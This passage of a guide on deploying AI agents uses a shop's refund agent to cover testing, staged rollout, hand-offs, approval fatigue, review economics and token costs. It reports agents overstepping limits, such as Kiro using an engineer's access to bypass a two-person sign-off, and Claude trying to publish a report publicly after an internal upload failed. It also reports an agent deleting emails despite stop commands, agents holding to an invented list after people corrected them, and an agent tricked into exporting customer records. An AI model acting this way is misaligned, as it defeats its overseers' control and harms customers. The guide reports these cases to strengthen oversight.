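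Reid and colleagues suggest two other possibilities. The agent could submit each plan for approval, which gives the reviewer a definite list of actions. But an agent often changes its plan when a tool returns something unexpected, and then someone has to review it again. Alternatively, the company could treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more freedom as evidence of its reliability builds up. They note that the comparison is imperfect because nobody can hold an agent accountable for its actions. Unlike an apprentice, an agent can also change overnight if it gets a new model, which can make months of evidence out of date.

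Approving limits is the best starting point for a general-purpose agent because they still apply when the plan changes or a new model behaves differently. If the company can't enforce a limit on some serious harm, it should narrow the agent's scope instead.

### Tests before release

IMDA advises testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and handles errors. Testers should also repeat each test. In the airline experiment, GPT-4o mini without the extra checks succeeded in 30% of single attempts, but in all five attempts on only 8% of tasks.

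The shop should test the limits separately from the agent, so that the result doesn't depend on how well the model behaves that day. An engineer can send the payment system a refund request for $101, and then a 51st request within an hour, and confirm that it rejects both. Reid and colleagues recommend a more demanding version in which testers take the model's place and try to break out of its restrictions.

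Access to data needs its own tests. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether its internal agent would reveal information to staff who weren't authorised to see it. According to IMDA, the testers used seven accounts with different access rights, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas each account couldn't access, and compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. At the shop, a tester could log in as one customer and try to learn about another's order.

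Before running the tests, the shop should decide which results will block the release. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a rule for a conversational agent. A release goes ahead if it passes every check, waits for a person's decision if it passes at least 60%, and is blocked below that. The 60% threshold would be dangerous for refunds if staff came to assume that a waiting release was probably fine. A single failure that lets the agent pay a refund twice should block the release, even if the agent passes every other check.

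### Staged release

Tests can't reproduce everything real customers do, so the agent should take on live work in stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with replays of known failures and moving through simulation and sandbox tests to shadow mode, in which the agent handles real cases but its decisions have no effect. A canary release follows, which exposes only a small share of live work to the new agent. The refund agent's stages could look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

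| Stage | What the agent does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides 1,000 past complaints, five times each, without a payment tool | Wrong decisions in more than 2% of runs, or any second refund for the same item |
| Sandbox | Uses a copy of the payment system that moves no money, while testers attack it | Any request that gets past a limit |
| Shadow mode | Records what it would do with live complaints, while staff make the real decisions | 16 or more wrong decisions in 1,000 complaints |
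| Approval | Prepares real refunds, which staff approve or reject | 16 or more wrong proposals in 1,000, or any payment without approval |
| Small trial | Pays up to 20 refunds a day of at most $20 each | Any double payment, or any payment missing from the log |
| Wider use | Pays up to 50 refunds an hour of at most $100 each | Any breach of a limit, or 16 or more wrong refunds in a checked sample of 1,000 |

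The figure of 16 allows for chance. An agent with a true error rate of 1% will make about 10 mistakes in 1,000 complaints and reach 16 only about 5% of the time. An agent with a true error rate of 2% will reach 16 about 84% of the time. Staff make mistakes too, so when they disagree with the agent, a second employee should decide who was right.

Shadow mode is the quickest way to look for the rare errors of judgement that a small trial would probably miss. To be 95% confident that serious errors affect fewer than one case in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. That would take 150 days in the small trial but about eight days in shadow mode, which can cover all 400 daily refunds. *The Integrator Advantage* adds that shadow mode reveals missing data and corrections that employees had been making without telling anyone.

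But shadow mode never moves money, so it can't reveal a fault in the payment step. If the payment system responds slowly, for example, the agent might assume a refund failed and send it again. The small trial is meant to find such faults while each one costs at most $20.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a canary release needs a stop condition set in advance and a person with the authority to stop it. The agent also shouldn't be able to change itself during the trial, because it would then differ from the version that passed the tests. For agents that modify records, the paper suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be safer than a canary release, so the shop's plan puts both before the small trial.

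A company can also widen use by adding people and systems instead of money. According to IMDA, when GovTech introduced coding agents in October 2025, it limited them to its own employees and low-risk systems and blocked connections to outside tools. During this first phase, it built central logging and tested a controlled way of connecting to approved tools. By May 2026, it was starting to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow.

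A move to a wider stage should be reversible. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run IT services, recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if it starts taking more actions that the evidence doesn't support, or if the data available for monitoring it changes. The shop therefore needs to keep enough staff who can process refunds by hand. Otherwise, a manager who sees the error rate climb will be tempted to leave the agent running because there aren't enough people to take over.

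## Hand-offs between agents and people, and between agents

Keeping enough staff to take over from the refund agent helps only if they know what the agent has already done. A hand-off transfers a task, its context and the responsibility for it between an agent and a person or between two agents. It can go wrong even when both sides do their part correctly.

The shop has five kinds of hand-off. In delegation, a person gives the agent a task. In approval, the agent keeps the task but waits at an approval checkpoint for a person to allow one action. In escalation, the agent passes a case it can't settle to a person, who finishes it. In a takeover, a person takes work away from the agent, whether or not the agent asked for help. In a transfer, one agent passes work to another.

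Confusing these can leave work undone. If an employee thinks they are approving one refund, but the agent has escalated the whole complaint, nobody will write back to the customer. Each hand-off should therefore state which kind it is and supply six items:

| | Delegation | Approval | Escalation | Takeover | Transfer between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Settle this complaint under the returns policy | What the refund is for | What the customer wants | What the agent was trying to do | The part of the task the second agent should do |
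| State | The complaint and the order | The facts for and against paying | What the agent found out and what is still unclear | What is running or waiting now | The data needed, with its sources |
| Actions already taken | Earlier replies to the customer | Any refund or replacement for the same order | Everything the agent sent, paid or promised | The same, including unconfirmed payments | Everything the first agent did |
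| Authority | Refunds of up to $100 | This refund, once | The employee's own limits | Power to stop the agent and cut its access | Only what this part of the task needs |
| Deadline | When the customer expects an answer | When the request expires | When the customer expects an answer | When the next waiting action will run | When the first agent needs the result |
| Who is now responsible | The agent's owner | The approver for the decision, the owner for carrying it out | The employee who accepts the case | The person who took over | The second agent's owner for this part, the first agent's owner for the whole |

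Definitions of delegation differ on whether it transfers responsibility. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf, while *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes responsibility and accountability. The narrower definition suits the shop better, because the head of customer service stays responsible for the agent's refunds.

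### A refund with one item missing

Suppose a customer reports that an $80 kettle arrived broken. The agent sends a refund request at 10:02, but the payment system is slow and doesn't confirm it. After ten minutes, the agent escalates the case to an employee with this note: "Customer reports a broken kettle and has sent a photo. Eligible for a refund or a replacement. Please settle by 5 pm."

The note gives the goal, the state and the deadline. The employee has authority to settle the case and accepts responsibility for it. But the note leaves out the action already taken, so the employee doesn't know about the refund request and sends a new kettle. At 10:40 the payment system pays the delayed refund. The customer now has a kettle and $80. The shop's limit on total refunds per order doesn't prevent this, because the shop has paid only one refund.

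Reid and colleagues recommend structured hand-offs, in which the sender fills in a fixed set of fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a travel assistant passes on a request for flights to Sydney without saying where the traveller is departing from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. In a structured hand-off, the empty fields for airport and cabin class would have made the agent ask before booking.

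A form can require every field to be filled in, but it can't ensure that the entries are true. The refund agent's model might write "none" under payments already sent, even if it has sent one. Ordinary code should fill in that field from the payment log, and cancel or freeze any pending payment before the case reaches an employee. Free text is still useful for the customer's story, which won't fit into a few fields.

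### Hand-off failures in 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the researchers who built ROGUE-AI, looked for failures like this in public records. They started with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar catalogue. They searched these by product name, tag and title and removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They then checked the candidates against news reports and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no failure between an agent and people, leaving 695.

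Two of the researchers described what went wrong in a random 200 of the incidents and grouped the descriptions into failure modes, revising them over more than 16 rounds. They also coded each incident's autonomy. It was low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched. An agent that waits for approval therefore counts as highly autonomous. The two coded 139 incidents independently and agreed closely. Their 12 modes, with the number of incidents at each level of autonomy, are:

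| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 45 | 36 |
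| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or hand-off failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the harm | 22 | 20 |
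| Behavioural drift | The agent gradually moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users rely too much on the agent for support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

One incident can show several modes, so the counts add up to more than 695.

Of the 60 late interventions, 54 occurred at high autonomy. PocketOS is one of them, since nobody could have reacted within nine seconds. In another, someone used a request that looked like routine administration to trick a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. There was no approval checkpoint, and the firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left.

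In the failed hand-offs, people did try to intervene. The owner of the AI assistant that deleted more than 200 emails sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it. A stop command typed into a chat is only more text for the model to process, so the refund agent needs a stop button that cuts off its payment access directly.

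All 12 failure modes occurred at both low and high autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form failures take but doesn't eliminate them. For example, "no timely intervention" includes a low-autonomy case in which a phone alert announced the winner of a darts championship before the final, and a high-autonomy case in which a database was deleted.

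This finding is weaker than it sounds, because categories broad enough to cover both a wrong darts result and a deleted database will probably turn up at any level of autonomy. The researchers also developed the categories from a collection that was 65% low-autonomy incidents, which they acknowledge could have shaped the result. The highly autonomous cases are mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed about 230 in total. None of those 23 needed a new category, but the study's counts can't show how often any failure happens.

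The study better supports the narrower point that an approval checkpoint can itself fail. An agent may skip the checkpoint, or the checkpoint may not cover the one operation that matters. The agent may also inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve its actions. According to the study, Kiro did this when it used an engineer's access to bypass a two-person sign-off. Finally, the reviewers may approve everything.

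### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People were failing to supervise machines long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the operator's problems instead of eliminating them. The machine does the routine work, and the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. As the machine improves, the operator gets less practice and becomes less prepared to take over.

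Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. If the refund agent is right 99 times in 100, an employee will probably come to assume the next proposal is right too. Approval fatigue comes instead from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Cutting the number of requests should reduce fatigue, but an employee who trusts the agent completely could still approve the only request of the day without checking it.

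The largest measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment that Anthropic arranged with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request in each coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

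Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't easily explain why most testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Testers had less to lose than engineers working on their own systems, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

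*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to check requests less, so scrutiny may be weakest where agents do the most. The respondents weren't a representative sample, and they may have misjudged their own habits.

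Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve actions faster. So a warning email to the shop's reviewers is unlikely to be enough.

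Reviewers can also work hard but check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent, ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. At the shop, an employee could spend five minutes studying a photo of a broken kettle without checking whether the customer had sent the same photo last month.

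### Why reviewing fewer refunds can be safer

If staff review all 400 daily refunds at 90 seconds each, the work takes 10 hours a day. If four of those refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones, an average of 1.2 wrong refunds a day get through.

Now suppose a rule selects 40 refunds for review and the agent pays the rest. The reviews take one hour. If the 40 include three of the four wrong refunds, and reviewers with more time and attention catch 95% of those, they miss an average of 0.15. The fourth is paid without review, so an average of 1.15 wrong refunds are paid each day, slightly fewer than when staff reviewed everything.

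In general, the share of harmful actions that reviewers intercept is

*d* = *s* × *c*

Here *s* is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, and *c* is the share of those the reviewer catches. Reviewing everything gives 1 × 0.70 = 0.70, and reviewing the selection gives 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71. The result is the same *d* as in the formula for expected loss.

The main benefit of reviewing only the selected 40 refunds is the saving in staff time, which is much larger than the difference in errors. At $30 an hour, reviewing all 400 costs $300 a day and prevents $224 of losses, so the shop would be better off reviewing none. Reviewing the selected 40 costs $30 a day and prevents $228.

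This result depends on selecting well. If the 40 include only two of the four wrong refunds, an average of 2.1 get through. If the shop picks the 40 at random, about 3.6 get through. With a 95% catch rate, the selection must contain at least 74% of the wrong refunds to match a full review. The catch rate matters just as much as the selection. If the shop's reviewers caught only 17%, like Anthropic's testers early in a session, about 3.5 wrong refunds would get through even with the good selection.

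The shop could build its selection rule from past mistakes. Signs of a wrong refund include a large amount, a second complaint about the same order, a new account or a missing photo. The shop should test the rule on past refunds that it didn't use to write the rule. It should also check some of the unselected refunds after payment, though this finds problems slowly. If one of the 360 unselected refunds is wrong each day, checking ten a day at random finds a wrong one about every 36 days on average.

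*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewers who are perfectly reliable for a set number of requests, then lose two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the decline began after 25 requests, sending every action for approval let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent 64% of actions for approval and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. These results follow from the assumed fatigue, and no real reviewers took part, so the simulation shows that too much review can backfire but not how many requests real staff can handle before it does.

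An attacker could exploit tired reviewers. When Turan hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones, and the system sent most of the harmless ones for approval, the malicious action succeeded 40% of the time. A fraudster could try this at the shop by sending dozens of trivial complaints before a false one.

### Fewer and clearer requests

IMDA advises requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own checkpoints. Dayos applies similar reasoning in its tiers for help-desk tickets. Another way to reduce approval requests is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, but notes that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured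 correctly.

Asking people to approve a whole plan instead of each step also reduces the number of requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may pay more attention to plans or disagree with them more often. Plan approval is better suited to a task such as reorganising a database than to issuing a refund, which usually involves only one consequential step.

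Too many checkpoints can lead users to switch them all off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

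Companies can also make a careless click less dangerous. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The study's system limited what each "Always Allow" covered, for example to one folder or one company's email addresses. The shop could similarly let an employee give a week's approval for all refunds of up to $20 on one faulty batch of kettles.

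The Chinese technology company Tencent combines several of these ideas in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. According to IMDA, the agent can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) is permanent for a project or command. Network requests also need approval. Rules marked "allow", "ask" or "deny" govern outside tools, and a newly connected tool server needs an extra check before first use. Teams can relax the settings for low-risk projects, such as internal documentation.

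CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, for example by saying that a backup command won't change the original database. The scheme is weakest for shell commands, which get the longest-lasting approval even though they can delete a whole database. Tencent partly addresses this by monitoring for suspicious commands and asking for approval even if the user has already approved a similar one. The case study gives no figures on harmful approvals, so it doesn't show how well the scheme works.

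Clearer requests don't always lead to better decisions. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The shop should therefore test the wording of its requests on real mistakes. A request worded "third refund this month, no photo" will probably help more than a clearer version of the agent's argument for paying.

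### Testing the reviewers

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions (the override rate) and how long reviews take. A low override rate may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping, and very short reviews may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias.

A low override rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is usually right. If 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides only 1% of them. Anthropic concedes that most of the requests its users approved were probably safe, so their 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that they were careless. Short reviews are ambiguous too, since some refund decisions are obvious.

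The shop can resolve this by putting known mistakes into the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues recommend. If reviewers override 1% of ordinary proposals but catch 95% of planted errors, the agent is probably good. If they override the same 1% but catch only 20% of planted errors, the reviewers are probably rubber-stamping.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 79%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the payment system must block any that a reviewer approves. The shop shouldn't set a target for the override rate, because staff could meet it by rejecting valid refunds.

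A poor result isn't necessarily the reviewers' fault. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Training also matters, but it can't make up for a workload that exceeds the time reviewers have.

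### When no reviewer answers

IMDA's advice to refuse by default also applies when no supervisor is reachable, or when an agent tries something that no approval policy covers. This works well for refunds, because delaying one until morning does little harm, while the shop may never recover the money from a wrong one. But if no supervisor answers, the shop should treat the request as delayed and not tell the customer that it has rejected the claim. After two hours, for example, the request could go to a second named employee.

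Refusing an action can be riskier than allowing it. If an agent asks for permission to freeze an account that a thief is emptying, the theft continues while the agent waits for an answer. The company should set the default for each type of action by comparing the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from not acting.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to reach the same goal. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. Similarly, if an employee refuses an $80 refund, the agent might offer an $80 voucher instead. The refusal should therefore cover any compensation for that order, and both the payment and voucher systems should enforce it.

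### Teams of agents

Hand-offs between agents have the same problems as other hand-offs, and they may happen without a person seeing them. Suppose the shop adds an agent that answers customers' questions and has no payment tool. If it asks the refund agent to pay someone, the refund agent may treat the request as already authorised. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority passed on at each hand-off and checking it again before every sensitive action. The payment system should itself check the order, whichever agent sent the request.

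False information can also spread from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent created an empty file named after the list, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Recording the source of each fact in a hand-off makes invented information easier to spot.

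A team can fail even if every hand-off is complete, because no agent checks the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on tasks where safety conflicts with a business goal. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals.

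Each team had eight coding agents and a manager agent that divided the work into eight parts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, of 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from a team's results on a different task.

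Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The explanation is weaker for the recommender task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

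Having agents review each other's work didn't consistently close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. A group chat partly helped two models on the sepsis task.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work, and to make one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to check the whole program and change any part of it. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and within a few points of it on the recommender for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, a similar combination also worked best with the model that had shown a clear gap.

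All five models came from Anthropic, so the remedy may work differently with other models. The tasks also forced a choice between safety and cost, which many ordinary tasks don't. But the shop could easily have the same problem with responsibility. If one agent sends replacements and another pays refunds, both can follow their rules and still give a customer a new kettle and $80. Ordinary code that compares refunds with replacements would catch that mistake more cheaply than another agent could. The shop also needs a named person who checks complete orders for mistakes nobody has thought of and has the authority to stop either agent.

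## What tool calls cost and how to limit spending

Every extra agent, check and hand-off adds to the cost of a task. The shop pays for model tokens, outside tools, computing, human review and errors. Tokens are the units of text that vendors bill, and each averages about three-quarters of an English word. A refund that takes the agent ten steps might cost:

| Cost | Assumption | Per refund |
|---|---|---|
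| Model tokens | 140,000 input and 3,000 output tokens, at $2 and $10 per million | $0.31 |
| Outside tools | One web search, at $10 per 1,000 | $0.01 |
| Computing | Two minutes of running time, at $0.08 an hour | Under $0.01 |
| Human review | 90 seconds, at $30 an hour | $0.75 |
| Errors | 1% of refunds wrong, reviewers miss 30% of those, $80 each | $0.24 |

The total is about $1.31, and review costs more than twice as much as the tokens. The token, search and computing prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and apply to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model. The last row leaves out the staff time needed to fix errors.

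Token prices differ by a factor of 100 between models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's price list, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave these standard prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Input read from a cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
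| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

### Why risk staff should look at spending

A sudden rise in spending can be the first sign that an agent is stuck. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. In the most expensive runs, agents went back to view and edit the same files much more often, but they were no more accurate than in runs of moderate cost. The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. These models date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may waste less. If the refund agent retries a payment, it can also pay the customer twice.

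Pressure to save money can also lead managers to remove controls. Review is the largest cost in the shop's table, so a manager who has to cut costs will look there first. But the wrong refunds that reviewers would have caught don't appear on any vendor's invoice, and neither do the extra errors from switching to a weaker model. Finance can set the budget, but a risk reviewer should see any saving that removes a check or changes the model.

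### How token use grows

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software usually sends the whole history again at each step. Let *c* be the starting context (instructions, tool descriptions and the complaint) and *d* the tokens that each step adds. The first call sends *c* tokens, the second *c* + *d*, the third *c* + 2*d*, and the *n*th *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Since 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (*n* − 1) equals *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the total input over *n* steps is

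*nc* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

With *c* = 5,000 and *d* = 2,000, ten steps use 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 tokens. Fifty steps use 250,000 + 2,450,000 = 2,700,000 tokens, about 19 times as many for five times the steps. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the input cost rises from $0.28 to $5.40.

A large *c* is expensive because it adds to the bill at every step. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that descriptions of more than 100 tools added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the start of each session at Uber. An extra 50,000 tokens would add $1 to a ten-step refund, so giving an agent only the tools it needs saves money as well as reducing risk.

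*d* can also jump without warning. In one of Uber's tests, a database query that returned 50 rows used 1.43 million tokens when the results passed through the model, and 900 when ordinary code handled them. Strangers can raise the shop's costs too. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper comes to about 125,000 tokens. If a customer attached one to a complaint and the agent read it at the start, sending it to the model ten times would cost $2.50.

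### Caching and shorter histories

Caching lowers the price of repeated text without changing the number of tokens. The vendor stores text it has already processed and charges less when the next call repeats it. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the input price to read it back. If each step stores only its new text and reads the rest, ten steps cost 8 cents instead of 28, and 50 steps cost 78 cents instead of $5.40. The cost still grows faster than the number of steps, since five times as many steps cost almost ten times as much.

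Approval checkpoints can undo part of this saving. If an employee takes ten minutes to answer, the stored text expires, and the next call has to store the whole history again. Storing a history of 103,000 tokens again makes that call cost 26 cents instead of 2. Uber's engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes, so the company switched those sessions to one-hour storage, which costs twice the input price but keeps the text available through longer breaks.

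Shortening the history does reduce the number of tokens. If the software summarises older steps so that no call exceeds 25,000 tokens, 50 steps use at most 1.25 million tokens instead of 2.7 million, plus the tokens used to write the summaries. Shortening also avoids surcharges on very long requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, lists double the input price for any request above 272,000 tokens, which the example agent would reach at its 135th step. Anthropic charges the normal rate for its current models at any request length.

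However, a summary can leave out something important. The personal assistant lost its user's instruction this way and deleted more than 200 emails, so the shop should keep its agent's instructions out of the text that the software summarises.

### Cost per completed task

An agent that fails still uses tokens. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct result as

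cost per completed task = *C* / *R*

where *C* is the average cost of an attempt and *R* is the chance that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the agent needs 1/*R* attempts on average. At 31 cents an attempt and an 80% success rate, a completed task costs 39 cents.

The formula also works only if a person or an automatic test detects each failure. A coding agent's tests may show that its repair doesn't work, but the shop has no such test for a false complaint. Nobody retries a mistaken refund that looks correct, so its cost is counted under errors.

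Attempts aren't independent either when some tasks are harder than others. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%. One attempt at each task completes half of them, an average of two attempts per completion. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, so allowing a second attempt raises completion only to 59% and increases the average to about 2.5 attempts per completion. If every task had a 50% chance, allowing a second attempt would raise completion to 75% and the average would stay at two.

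Huang then used recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks to estimate the effect of retries. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0%, but the cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32. The extra completions cost much more than that average, at about $3.02 each on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. If an engineer could do the same repair for $5, the company should allow two attempts and then pass the task to the engineer.

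### When the cheaper model costs more

If a person checks every attempt, the formula should include the cost of review. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models, adds 28 cents to each attempt for 20 seconds of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. With a review cost of *r* per attempt, a completed task costs (*C* + *r*)/*R*.

Suppose the shop compares a model that costs 31 cents an attempt and succeeds 95% of the time with one that costs 2 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. The success rates are invented, but 2 cents is roughly what GPT-6 Luna would charge for the same tokens. The results are:

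| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | $0.02 / 0.60 = $0.03 | $0.31 / 0.95 = $0.33 |
| With 75 cents of review | $0.77 / 0.60 = $1.28 | $1.06 / 0.95 = $1.12 |

The cheaper model ends up costing more than the other once review costs more than about 48 cents, which is 57 seconds of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. Undetected errors can matter even more. If one in 20 failures is an $80 refund that a reviewer wrongly approves, these refunds add an average of $1.60 to each attempt with the cheaper model and 20 cents with the other.

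Token prices can be misleading even without review, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The shop should test models on its own past complaints and compare their cost per correct decision.

### Uber's overrun

According to Fortune (2026), Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months after encouraging use with a leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used the tools. The spending came from heavy use rather than a malfunction. Use is easy to count, but Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the spending with useful new features for customers.

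Spending then roughly levelled off from April, although weekly agent requests in August were 9.4 times their February level, as Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports. Medisetty, an Uber engineer, credits several changes. The company tests models on its own work and picks those with the best balance of cost and quality. It gives well-defined subtasks to a weaker model by default and summarises any history that reaches 400,000 tokens. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. Uber made many changes at once, so we can't tell from these figures which ones worked.

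Medisetty also writes that Uber chose alerts over strict caps. Engineers see a running total of their spending and get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of the expected amount, and a manager has to approve a higher tier. Hamza, citing Bloomberg in *Uber Caps AI Coding Tools After Burning Annual Budget in 4 Months*, describes a firmer limit of $1,500 per engineer per month for each tool, which engineers need permission to exceed. Uber may have changed its policy between the two accounts.

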